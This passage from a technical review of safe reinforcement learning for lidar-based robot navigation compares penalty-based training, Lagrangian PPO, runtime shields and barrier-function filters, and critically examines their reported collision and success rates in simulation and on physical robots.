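Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli used 21 lidar readings around the full circle, six discrete actions and ten training runs per method. They tested the policies in an arena that they had not used for training:

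| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Violation penalty, hand-written properties only | 8.2 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Violation penalty, CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

CROP had the lowest cost, but with ten runs per method, its lead over the fixed penalty could be due to chance. Hand-written properties had a high cost of 84.9, even though the violation penalty beat the fixed penalty in the earlier study. The two studies use the name PPO_violation for different methods. The earlier one added a generated property at each unsafe state, whereas this one used only the hand-written list. It therefore would not have penalized collisions that no property covered, which may explain the high cost, although the two studies also used different sensors and actions.

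These policies also show that a low violation rate on a short list of properties can be misleading. The team verified all the trained policies against five hand-written properties. In both training environments, the policies trained on hand-written properties had the second-lowest total violation rate, higher than CROP's but lower than that of the policies trained with the fixed penalty. But in the new arena, their collision cost was 35 times that of the fixed-penalty policies.

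### Practising near past collisions

The collected boxes can also provide starting points for training episodes, as in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024). With probability $\varepsilon$ (here not the box size), the simulator places the robot in a situation similar to one where it failed, and otherwise at a random starting point. The probability falls during training so that the robot doesn't practise only difficult cases. This method keeps its boxes between episodes and merges two boxes only if the ends of their ranges are close for every input.

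Marzari and colleagues tested the idea on walking robots, power grids and navigation, with hundreds of random seeds, and report safer behaviour and faster learning. They also prove that the mixed starting points preserve the worst-case improvement guarantee of the underlying algorithm, TRPO. That guarantee applies to the reward, so it doesn't rule out collisions. To measure safety, they verify how often the trained navigation policy avoids collisions in the collected boxes. This is a demanding test of the situations the robot practised, but it leaves out dangers it never met.

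### The 2025 version and its guarantee

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with a probabilistic guarantee for the sampled violation value.

Hoeffding's inequality shows what such a guarantee can look like. If $m$ independent samples give an estimate $\hat Z$ of the true share $Z$, then with 95% confidence

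$$|\hat Z-Z|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}} .$$

The error is at most 13.6 percentage points for 100 samples and 1.4 points for 10,000. But such a guarantee applies to the penalty, not the trained robot, because it covers only one network on one set of preconditions, and the next training update changes that network.

Marzari and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks and real-world robot navigation tasks. They report that it reduced the number of unsafe states the agents encountered and performed better than existing methods.

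### Limiting the collision cost instead

Lagrangian PPO treats collisions as a cost with a limit. Let $\psi(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $\psi_C(\pi)$ its expected collision cost, and $l$ the limit. The algorithm maximizes

$$\psi(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(\psi_C(\pi)-l\big)$$

and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it learns. If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and collisions count for more. If the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls towards zero. In the CROP study the limit was 5 for fixed obstacles, so a policy with a cost of 4 satisfied it and had little reason to improve. A very low limit can make the robot so cautious that it stops reaching its target.

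Both 2023 studies based the limit on the average cost of the penalty methods, so the similar collision costs are partly a result of the design. Lagrangian PPO reached far fewer goals, which is a more informative result.

Kim and colleagues tested Lagrangian PPO on a robot with continuous speeds. They trained policies with 50 random seeds and reported the five best, which collided in 5 to 9% of runs and succeeded in 85 to 88%. Their two fully trained policies from ordinary PPO collided in about 3% of runs and succeeded in 87 to 88%. The Lagrangian PPO policies collided more often, although Kim and colleagues describe the method as a marginal improvement over ordinary PPO. The rates varied by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the difference is uncertain. Training with ordinary PPO also discouraged collisions, since the reward subtracted 1 for each one.

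Other results are more favourable to the constrained method. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, trained policies for a simulated aquatic drone. They report collisions in 11.2% of runs for ordinary PPO, 0.007% for PPO with a penalty and 0.001% for Lagrangian PPO. The last figure would mean one collision in 100,000 runs, so the two smaller values may be fractions, equal to 0.7% and 0.1%. Either way, both methods greatly reduced collisions, and Lagrangian PPO succeeded about as often as ordinary PPO.

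How well a collision limit works therefore depends heavily on the task and on the limit itself. None of these comparisons tests the violation penalty on a lidar robot with continuous speeds, where an engineer would most want to know whether it helps.

### What collected properties inherit

Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, calls hand-designed specifications brittle and presents automatic property collection as a way to rely on them less. Collected properties also have weaknesses, because each one generalizes from a crash.

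A hand-written property can cover far more of the observation space than a box collected from a crash. The hand-written forward property for the Turtlebot with 11 beams covers 5% of all possible observations, while a box 0.05 wide in each of the 13 inputs covers less than one part in $10^{16}$. Even boxes from thousands of crashes would miss most of the dangerous region, unless merging enlarged them a great deal. Marchesini and colleagues found that preconditions covering every target position gave better results than small regions of a fixed size, although the fixed-size regions still did better than a plain collision penalty. An engineer can do the same with collected boxes by removing the bounds on the target's position, which doesn't affect whether the robot hits a wall.

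CROP also assumes that the last action caused the crash. That is often true for a robot that stops after each step, but a robot with continuous speeds may have made its mistake several steps earlier, when it could still brake. CROP's six actions include standing still, so if a moving obstacle hits a stationary robot, the method creates a property that forbids standing still, even though that may have been the best action available. Conversely, if every movement would have caused a collision, the new property forbids only the one the robot tried.

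With continuous actions, the engineer also has to decide which actions are similar enough to the one that caused a crash to be forbidden with it. For a simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues forbade actions that matched the one that caused the crash up to decimal precision. Suppose a ground robot crashes at a forward speed of 0.84, and the property forbids speeds that round to 0.8. A speed of 0.95 would cause the same crash but satisfies the property, so the policy could reduce its penalty by driving faster. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, it is safer to forbid every speed at or above the one that caused the crash.

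Obstacles that the sensors miss can lead to properties that penalize correct behavior. If the robot hits a chair leg between two beams, the observation before the crash looks like open floor. CROP would draw a box around that observation and forbid driving forward inside it. A sensible policy drives forward on nearly all such observations, so the sampled penalty is close to its maximum even though the decision was right given the available information.

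Merging can make this worse. Suppose the robot hits two chair legs in one episode, with front readings of 0.3 and 0.9 and no reading in the danger zone either time. The merging rule always merges two such boxes. The resulting property forbids driving forward at any front reading from 0.25 to 0.9 when the other inputs are also in their merged ranges.

An engineer can filter out these cases by keeping a collected property only if a beam near the direction of travel had a short reading before the crash. The discarded crashes are still worth recording because they show which obstacles the lidar misses, and so where the robot needs more beams or a different sensor.

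## Experiments that enforce the property while the robot runs

Training with a violation penalty reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, so the trained policy may still choose a forbidden action. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break a property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review article, presents shields as a way to make reinforcement learning provably safe. But the proof covers only the shield's rules, which can omit the same obstacles as the properties an engineer gives to a verifier.

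### One step with a shield

A shield doesn't need the policy's weights. At each step it does the following:

1. It receives the current observation and the action the policy proposes.
2. It puts both into the rules and works out whether each rule holds.
3. If all of them hold, it passes the action on to the motors.
4. If any rule fails, it looks for another action that satisfies all of them and sends that one instead.

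When the robot has three discrete moves, step 4 only has to try the other two. Continuous speeds give infinitely many candidate actions, so the shield has to use a solver. This search is much easier than verifying a network because only the two parts of the action are unknown.

Suppose the Turtlebot-sized robot's policy proposes to drive 10 cm straight ahead, and the beam 30° to the left reads 17 cm. As calculated earlier, the driving rule allows at most 7.7 cm straight ahead, so the shield rejects the action. The robot could drive a little under 7.7 cm instead. It could also turn right by about 1.6°, which moves the obstacle just outside the strip the robot needs, and then drive the full 10 cm.

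Which of these permitted actions is nearest depends on how the engineer measures distance. If 1 cm of driving counts as much as 1° of turning, the small turn is closer. Kim, Corsi and colleagues, who built a shield from the turning and driving rules derived earlier, minimize only the change in the turning output. Their measure keeps the robot's heading but ignores how far it drives, so the solver could return 7 cm, a standstill or even a short reverse. An engineer who wants the robot to keep making progress should also include forward movement in the measure.

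### When the rules forbid every action

Step 4 fails if no action satisfies all the rules. A set of rules is realizable if this can never happen. For rules about a single decision, that means

$$\forall o\;\;\exists a:\;\;\varphi_1(o,a)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_k(o,a),$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action and $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k$ are the rules. The formula doesn't mention a network, so an engineer can check it once, before training, and the answer applies to every policy that will use the shield.

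Safety rules for the discrete Turtlebot can conflict. Suppose the robot may not drive forward with an obstacle close ahead, turn left with one close on the left, or turn right with one close on the right. Each rule is sensible, but at the end of a narrow dead end they forbid all three of the robot's moves. Amir and colleagues avoided this conflict by making each property apply only when the other beams are clear. Verification can leave out the dead end this way, but a shield must still return an action when the robot is in one.

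Allowing the robot to stand still seems to solve the problem. Suppose the continuous robot has the same dimensions as before, its front beam reads 8 cm, and the beams 30° to either side read 11 cm. The side readings are below the 11.3 cm threshold for turning, so the robot may not turn either way. Its front edge is 7 cm from the lidar, so it may drive forward by less than 1 cm. If there is another wall close behind, the rules allow only standing still and tiny movements, which is enough to make them realizable in this position.

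But the rules don't always permit a stop. If sensor noise lowers the front reading to 6.5 cm, the driving rule requires the robot to reverse by more than 5 mm. If the rear reading is also 6.5 cm and the rear edge is 7 cm from the lidar, the reversing rule requires it to advance by more than 5 mm. No action satisfies both rules, so a realizability check that includes such readings fails. The engineer can exclude them by assuming that no reading is shorter than the distance from the lidar to the robot's edge, but then the shield isn't guaranteed to find an action that satisfies the rules when noise breaks the assumption.

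Stopping isn't always safe either. A stationary robot can't hit a static obstacle, but a moving obstacle can still hit the robot. A fast-moving robot needs room to brake, so a stop command can come too late. A boat that cuts its motors drifts with the current. Even where stopping is safe, a robot that stops too often may never reach its goal.

An engineer can know that a set of rules is unrealizable without knowing which rules conflict, and the conflict can be hard to find when there are dozens of beams and several rules for each. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) work on explaining such failures in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*.

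### A rule against going in circles

Kim and colleagues found that a shield with only collision rules often left the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. The policy kept outputting actions that would drive the robot at the obstacle, and the shield kept replacing them until the run timed out. They therefore added a rule that forbids the robot from repeating itself.

The shield keeps a queue of the last $L_Q$ steps. Each entry holds the robot's position $(x,y)$, its heading $r$ and the action $(a_0,a_1)$ it took there. Real-valued positions are almost never exactly equal, so the shield divides the poses into $G_P$ cells and the actions into $G_A$ cells. The shield forbids an action if the queue already contains an entry with the same pose cell and the same action cell. For example, a robot that has turned right, turned back left and returned to its first pose cell may not make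 the same right turn again.

The loop properties that Amir and colleagues verified covered only turns on the spot. This rule also stops a robot from circling the same block of furniture, if one lap fits in the queue. A queue of 13 entries is too short to detect a lap of 40 steps. The rule needs the robot's position and heading, which are not inputs to a policy that uses only range readings and the target's direction.

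The loop rule makes realizability harder to check because whether an action is allowed now depends on earlier steps. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent on a line, whose position $x$ changes by its action $a$. The obvious way to describe its motion is to set the current position equal to the previous position plus the previous action. In temporal logic, this requires an operator that recalls the exact previous value of a variable. That value depends on the one before it, and so on without limit. A program that checks realizability for such formulas may never finish.

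They avoid the operator by describing the motion forwards and only in terms of regions. For every region $R$ of the line,

$$\square\big((x+a)\in R\;\rightarrow\;\bigcirc\,(x\in R)\big),$$

where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". The current position and action already determine which region the agent will be in, so the shield can foresee a forbidden return and prevent it. Exact positions no longer have to be carried from step to step. With 20 regions and a memory of 13 steps, there are at most $20^{13}$ region histories, or about $8\times10^{16}$. That is far too many to list, but it is finite, so the question is decidable: an algorithm exists that always finishes with a yes or a no.

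The shield needs a finite horizon to keep the number of histories finite, and predictable motion to tell which region an action leads to. Kim and colleagues prove the result for formulas in which the current values fully determine every next value the formula uses. The robot's pose meets this condition as long as its wheels don't slip, but its next lidar readings do not meet it, because a step forward can reveal an obstacle that no beam had hit. The method can therefore handle a rule about where the robot has been, but not one about what its sensors will read two steps from now.

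### An unrealizable shield that never failed in 500 episodes

Kim and colleagues ran the shield with nine combinations of queue length and number of action cells, without checking realizability first. The table shows in how many of 500 episodes the shield found no permitted action:

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
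| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

Long queues and coarse action cells cause the most failures, because a long queue forbids more cells and each coarse cell covers many actions. The offline check proved the combination of 100 entries and 30 cells unrealizable, but it never failed in the episodes, so an engineer judging by the episodes alone might choose it.

With a queue of 100 entries, the loop rule can leave the robot with no permitted action. The queue can hold all 30 action cells for a single pose cell, so a robot that made 30 different moves in the same place within 100 steps would have every action forbidden. This is rare enough that 500 episodes could miss it. With 13 entries, the rule can forbid at most 13 of the 30 action cells.

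Kim and colleagues say their later experiments used a verified combination with a queue length of 30 and 13 action cells, but the paper's table doesn't contain that combination. By the same count, a queue of 30 could forbid all 13 cells. They probably meant 30 cells and a queue length of 13.

Even 13 entries can be too many for a robot with obstacles close on every side. In the narrow dead end above, the collision rules allow little besides standing still. After a step or two, those few action cells are all in the queue, so the loop rule forbids them too. The rules as printed are therefore realizable only if some assumption about the surroundings excludes such dead ends. An engineer who reuses the rules should write that assumption down, because the check's result holds only for the places it covers.

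A safer design would let the robot break the loop rule when no other action is permitted. Repeating a move wastes time, whereas breaking a collision rule may damage the robot.

### Five policies with and without the shield

In these experiments, the simulated robot with 23 lidar beams has to reach a target in an unfamiliar rectangular room with stationary rectangular obstacles. Kim and colleagues tested two fully trained policies (Expert A and B), two from an earlier stage of training (Moderate A and B), and a deliberately bad one, which is Expert A without its lidar readings. The shield still received those readings.

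Each cell gives the percentage of successful runs and then the percentage with a collision, over five seeds of 100 runs each:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with nearest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87, 3 | 87, 0 | 90, 0 | 92, 0 |
| Expert B | 88, 3 | 87, 0 | 90, 0 | 90, 0 |
| Moderate A | 77, 1 | 76, 0 | 79, 0 | 80, 0 |
| Moderate B | 85, 4 | 85, 0 | 87, 0 | 87, 0 |
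| Expert A without lidar | 22, 78 | 40, 0 | 47, 1 | 69, 1 |

The collision rules removed every recorded collision but hardly changed the success rates of the first four policies. Runs that would have ended in a crash mostly ended in a timeout instead. For the policy without lidar, 60% of runs timed out. Adding the loop rule raised the success rate of every policy, by 2 to 3 percentage points for the first four and 7 for the one without lidar. Choosing the nearest permitted action made little difference to a good policy but raised the success rate of the one without lidar from 47 to 69%. This policy still receives the target's position, so an action close to the one it proposes tends to move the robot toward the target.

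The differences among the four normal policies are small compared with the 2-to-5-point spread between seeds. The drop in collisions is clearer, although 500 runs can still miss rare collisions.

The last row of the table shows collisions in 1% of runs, or about five in 500. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to partial observability and say that more beams would prevent them. This explanation is plausible because the corner of a box can point into the gap between two beams. It also means that the robot collided in those runs even though the shield made every action satisfy every rule.

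This row is also the strictest test of the rules, because a policy without lidar does nothing to avoid obstacles, so only the shield prevents collisions. The other four policies used the same shield and had no collisions, probably because they had learned to keep some distance from obstacles and rarely relied on the rules at close range. Kim and colleagues include the policy without lidar to show that the shield can guarantee safety whatever the policy does. Their result supports the weaker conclusion that the shield cut this policy's collisions from 78% to 1%.

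The collisions appeared only after Kim and colleagues added the loop rule. With the collision rules alone, the robot spent many runs stuck in front of an obstacle that its beams had already detected. The loop rule forces it to try other directions, so it probably passes more corners that lie between beams.

A comparison without hidden obstacles supports the explanation. Kim and colleagues also shielded four agents in a version of Particle World, where each agent has to cross to the opposite side while keeping a minimum distance from the others. Here the shield has the position of everything an agent could hit. The agents had not been trained to avoid one another, and 34 to 47% of unshielded runs ended in a collision. With the shield there were no collisions, and 93 to 97% of runs succeeded.

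### Switching the shield off where the policy is safe

In the single-agent Particle World, Corsi and colleagues found that a full shield, which checks every step, replaced only 5 to 11% of actions but made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute. These agents rarely collided even without a shield, so most of the replaced actions would probably have done no harm.

Their remedy, verification-guided shielding, runs the shield only where the policy's safety isn't established. Before deployment, they do the following for each policy:

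1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier, divides the input region into boxes that appear safe and boxes that contain violations.
2. Marabou tries to prove that each apparently safe box really is safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones.

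While the robot runs, it checks whether the current observation lies in an unsafe box and calls the shield only if it does. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which adds time but does not reduce safety. Corsi and colleagues also tried compressing the list into a short logical formula, but using it was slightly slower than searching the boxes, so they left it out of the timings.

The table compares the two kinds of shield, with five policies for each task. An overhead of 40× means that the computation takes 40 times as long as without a shield:

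| Task | Overhead, full shield | Overhead, guided shield | Steps with the guided shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40× | 13–22× | 29–45% |
| Mapless navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1–62% |

The saving varies a lot between policies. In mapless navigation, two of the policies had the shield on for more than half of the steps, and their overhead fell by only a fifth to a quarter. The other three had it on for 1 to 3% of steps, but their computation still took at least 1.5 times as long as without a shield, presumably because looking up the current box takes time at every step.

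Whether the overhead matters depends on the robot. If a small network needs 0.1 ms per decision, even a 40-fold slowdown brings that to only 4 ms, which is no problem for a robot that decides ten times a second. The absolute overhead also depends on the number of rules, and Corsi and colleagues used 1,000 formulas for each task.

The preparation took much longer than any online check. For each Particle World policy, ε-ProVe needed 4 to 8 minutes and Marabou 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. The engineer has to repeat the preparation after every retraining, since the boxes describe one particular network. A full shield doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't need to be updated after retraining.

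For mapless navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step to save time, so the shield was off in boxes that had passed only a sampling test and may still contain a small share of violating inputs. With the three policies that gained most, the robot spent more than 96% of its steps in such boxes. The lowest overheads in the table therefore come with a probabilistic guarantee, while the Particle World figures come with a formal one. Getting both low overhead and a formal guarantee for a lidar robot would require running the Marabou step, and these experiments don't show how long that would take or how many boxes would fail.

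### Steering around the policy's mistakes

Marzari and colleagues also use ε-ProVe to list a policy's unsafe regions in advance, but they try to keep the robot out of those regions. Their robot is the simulated aquatic drone from the training experiments. They remove the unsafe regions from the set of states the drone may enter and build a barrier function for the remaining states, so that the drone avoids the listed regions and any obstacle it detects.

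At each step, an optimizer compares the policy's action $u_\pi$ with the barrier condition. In its usual form, and with the condition from the section on multi-step proofs, the problem is

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\text{next state})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(\text{current state}).$$

In the earlier example, this condition lets a robot 37 cm from a wall advance by 10 cm. If the policy proposes 14 cm, the optimizer returns 10 cm. A shield that only forbids going closer than 17 cm would allow the full 14 cm, so the barrier function starts to slow the robot earlier. For the drone, the result is a pair of target speeds, and a second controller uses a model of the drone's dynamics to work out the motor commands needed to reach them.

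Marzari and colleagues tested this layer on policies from the three training methods compared earlier. With the layer switched on, none of the policies caused a collision. Success rates rose from 84.2 to 87.0% for ordinary PPO, from 89.7 to 96.7% for PPO with a collision penalty, and from 84.0 to 94.0% for Lagrangian PPO. The 2.8-point gain for ordinary PPO is much smaller than the variation between its results, 10 to 13 points.

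The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the layer's two parts. Keeping a distance from detected obstacles might have removed the collisions without the list of unsafe regions. A test with only the distance-keeping part switched on would show what the list adds. The list also comes from samples, so it can miss some unsafe inputs. Steering away from a region of inputs requires predicting how those inputs will change as the drone moves, which is easy for its speed but hard for range readings, because they can jump.

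### Shields that track every possible state

All the shields so far that use range readings check them one observation at a time. A shield with a memory can combine observations and keep a list of every state the robot might be in. It then permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, call this list the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the list $B$ becomes

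$$B'=\{s'\;:\;\exists s\in B \text{ with } P(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ and } O(z\mid s')>0\}.$$

In one test grid, an agent tries to reach an exit without entering a trap. It can't see where it is, only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. Its wheels sometimes slip, and a move then takes it two cells instead of one. Suppose it starts in cell 1 and moves right. If it then sees neither a trap nor the exit, it may be in cell 2 or 3. After another move to the right, it could be in cell 3, 4 or 5. If cell 5 is a trap, the shield has to forbid that second move. It must also forbid moves after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a trap.

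The shield needs a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the model includes everything that can really happen, the agent never enters a trap, during training or afterwards. In the experiments, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 after it, and shielded agents had none. The share of successful runs after training rose from 40% to 95%. Carr and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if the model's transitions differ from the real ones.

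Computing such a shield is slow because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states. For a trap grid with 257 states, the calculation took 6,314 seconds, and with 401 states it hadn't finished after more than a day. Carr and colleagues divide the grid into quarters and compute a smaller shield for each, which took 1,504 and 1,605 seconds for the same two grids. They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in size, but it is smaller where their table gives both figures. The largest model they could shield as a whole had 10,368 states, and the largest they could shield only in parts had 49,235.

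Real sensors make mistakes. If every observation has some chance of occurring in every state, no observation rules a state out, and the list of possible states only grows. A state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then restricts the robot as much as one with a probability of 49%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore track probabilities. They assume that the robot's motion is known exactly and estimate from labelled data how often the sensor gives each output in each state. Because the data are limited, they use a range for each rate instead of a single number.

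One of their examples has two states. For a robot, these could be a clear passage and a blocked one. Suppose the robot considers the passage clear with a probability between 40 and 60%. Its sensor then gives an output that occurs 70 to 90% of the time when the passage is clear and 20 to 40% of the time when it is blocked. In the worst case, the new probability that the passage is clear is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx 0.54,$$

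and in the best case it is 0.87. The shield uses the worst case. It lets the robot drive only if 0.54 is at least the threshold $\beta$ that the engineer has chosen, so a threshold of 0.6 blocks the move.

The guarantee covers a limited number of steps $H$. If a permitted action keeps the robot safe with probability at least $\gamma$ when the shield is right about the state, the whole run is safe with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. This bound holds if the estimated ranges contain the true rates, which they do with a chosen confidence. With $\beta=0.95$ and $\gamma=1$, the bound falls to 28% over 25 steps. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 increases it to 78%.

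Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a 7 by 7 obstacle grid in which the robot receives one of only three observations. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. Each shield had 200 runs at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible states | 1–2% | 98–99% | almost none |
| Single probability estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
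| Sampled range of probabilities | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Worst case over the full range | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The shield that blocked almost every run here uses a list of possible states, an approach from earlier work by Carr and colleagues. A shield of the same type did well in their grids, probably because those observations lacked the noise that Scarbro and Mangal added. The other shields also block runs, but less often. These shields are not realizable in the sense used above, because some runs end with no permitted action, and such runs tend to become more common as failures become rarer. An engineer would have to add a safe way for the robot to wait or ask for help.

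*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) found that a shield ran out of safe actions less often when agents could see farther. The agents shared a small grid and couldn't communicate. With three agents choosing randomly among the permitted moves on a 4 by 4 grid, the less cautious of two shields ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs when each agent could see one cell around it, and in 2% when each could see two. The share of runs in which all three agents reached their targets rose from 26% to 53%. There were no collisions in either case. The more cautious shield never ran out of actions because it usually kept the agents where they were, so all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

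None of these methods carries over easily to a mapless robot. The shield in the trap grid is given the trap locations and has to handle uncertainty only about the agent's position, but a robot in an unknown building isn't given the obstacle locations. A 7 by 7 grid where each cell may contain an obstacle has $2^{49}$ possible layouts, or about $5.6\times10^{14}$, before counting the robot's position. The largest model on which Scarbro and Mangal could run any of their shields had 344 states, and their worst-case method was practical only up to 50. If speeds and positions are continuous, the engineer also has to divide them into a finite number of cells first and bound the resulting error.

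## Evidence from physical robots and machines in service

Almost all the shielded robots in those experiments were simulated. A real robot has a noisy lidar and wheels that slip, and some surfaces deflect its laser. Such deflections made the verified racing cars crash in the shiny corridor.

### Staging a counterexample on a Turtlebot

A counterexample for the seven-beam Turtlebot is a list of nine numbers, and an engineer can build a scene to match it. Suppose the verifier returns a front reading of 16 cm, clear space on the other six beams, and a target half a metre away to the right. The engineer places a narrow block 16 cm in front of the lidar, marks the target, starts the policy and watches whether the robot drives into the block.

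Amir and colleagues confirmed two kinds of violation, collisions and endless loops, on a real Turtlebot 3. Their photographs show an arena with wooden obstacles and a yellow square as the target. They don't state which of the six properties the robot violated, how they arranged the obstacles or how many runs they made, and refer readers to a short video instead.

Loops are harder to reproduce because a single changed reading can end them. In simulation, a robot alternated between right and left turns until the team added an obstacle 30° to its left, and then it drove to the target. A loop on the real robot must therefore continue despite small variations between lidar scans. The slack margin probably helped, since it excluded turns that scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

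A successful reproduction rules out several ways a SAT answer could be a false alarm. It shows that the lidar can produce such readings, that the network on the robot behaves like the one in the verifier, and that the forward step ends in contact. But it doesn't show how often the collision happens in use, because the engineer chose the starting position. A staged trial can end in a crash every time even if the policy meets the dangerous readings on only one trip in 10,000.

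The trial also tested only the failures. Amir and colleagues don't report ordinary runs comparing the two policies that passed all six checks with the 778 that didn't, so we don't know how much safer their selection made the robot. If the rejected policies collided in 2% of runs and the selected ones in 0.5%, an engineer would need about 860 runs with each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

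### Real robots with and without a safety layer

Three later studies ran real robots with and without a program that corrects unsafe actions. The closest to mapless navigation with continuous speeds is *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025). On a Turtlebot3, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues tested the kind of barrier-function layer described earlier for the aquatic drone, with their three best Lagrangian PPO policies.

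In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) used a Stretch 2, a wheeled indoor robot, limited here to three discrete moves. A language model interprets the instruction, and a small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines the result with 11 lidar readings to choose the move. Only the small network needs verifying. Its properties must hold for every value the language model could pass to it, so a misunderstood instruction can't invalidate them. A shield checks the action whenever the input lies outside the regions that ε-ProVe labelled safe.

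The third study, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), put a learned safety filter behind a conventional planner on a delivery robot that drives at constant speed. The filter corrected the planner's commands 200 times a second.

| Study | Runs | Without the layer | With the layer | Highest rate still possible with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
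| Marzari and colleagues | 10 | 24.9% collided | none collided | 26% |
| Corsi and colleagues | 18 | 27.8% collided | none collided | 15% |
| *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* | 10 per method | at least 6 of 10 failed | none failed | 26% |

The last column gives the highest true failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. For the Turtlebot, ten runs without a collision can't exclude a collision rate as high as the 24.9% reported without the layer. If Marzari and colleagues made ten runs with each of the three policies, the limit falls to 9.5%. Neither run count accounts for the 24.9%, since no whole number of collisions in 10 or 30 runs gives that rate.

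The result for the Stretch is somewhat firmer. The percentages are consistent with five collisions in 18 runs without the shield and none in 18 runs with it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The robot reached its target in 11 runs in each condition, so failures without a collision rose from two to seven with the shield, much as they did in Kim and colleagues' simulations.

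The evidence that the Stretch's shield could safely stay off in some regions was weaker than in simulation, because Corsi and colleagues cut the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100 to save time. By the sampling formula given earlier, a box in which 0.5% of the inputs are unsafe passes a 100-sample test about 61% of the time. They report 97.6% confidence for the same 0.5% limit, so they must have calculated it differently.

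With the filter, the delivery robot's planner completed all ten obstacle layouts. Without it, the same planner completed at most four. This is the fair comparison for judging the filter, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A better planner completed seven layouts without any filter, but ten runs are too few to show whether the filtered planner is more reliable than that one.

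### 500 runs with a checked policy

He and colleagues made far more runs, 500 in total. They tested their continuous policy without a shield on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot, in a laboratory laid out like their simulator. The robot reached the target in 90% of runs and collided in 8%, compared with a collision rate of 1.7% in simulation. Some of these roughly 40 collisions may have been near misses if the team counted them as it did in simulation, where a run ended once the robot came within 0.4 m of an obstacle.

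The collision rate rose almost fivefold from simulation to the Jackal, but the safety rate, which He and colleagues define as the share of visited states that pass the reachability check, was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the robot. They take the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot, but it did not reflect the large loss of safety shown by the collisions. The check covers one control interval at a time, while the effects of sensor noise and motor delays, which they name as difficulties of the real robot, can build up over many steps.

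The Jackal runs don't show whether the method was safer than other training methods on that robot, because no collision rates were reported for the others. The Stretch also did much worse outside the simulator. In simulation, related policies without a shield had collided in only 1 to 3% of runs.

### How a full scan becomes a few inputs

The Stretch's lidar takes 1,080 readings per turn, a third of a degree apart. Corsi and colleagues reduce them to 11 inputs, 18° apart. For each direction, they average about five neighbouring readings, then average the result over the last three to five scans. If no valid reading remains, they use the maximum, 3 m.

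Each of these steps can make an obstacle look farther away than it is. The scans arrive ten times a second, so averaging five of them delays the distance reading by about 0.2 seconds. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s, the averaged distance is about 5 cm too long, and a rule meant to apply below 20 cm takes effect only at about 15 cm. When a beam straddles the edge of a box, two readings of 18 cm and three of 2 m average to 1.27 m.

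Treating missing readings as open space is riskier, because a surface that deflects the laser also produces a missing reading. The Stretch drove in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m with a lidar that reaches 12 m. In a space that small, every beam should hit something, so it would be safer to treat a missing reading as an obstacle. In a large hall, there may be no better choice than to treat it as open space, since distant walls return no signal either.

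The five properties for the Stretch also fail to cover some obstacles that its lidar detects. As written, the property for an obstacle straight ahead applies only if three neighbouring inputs are all below 20 cm. A flat board facing the robot 19 cm away must be more than 12 cm wide to meet that condition. None of the five properties covers a table leg that shortens only the front input.

*FAITH* (2026) reduces a humanoid robot's scan in a better way, by dividing the full circle into 64 sectors and keeping the nearest point in each. The hardware tests were demonstrations without collision statistics, so they don't show how much this helped, but the geometry is easy to work out for the Turtlebot.

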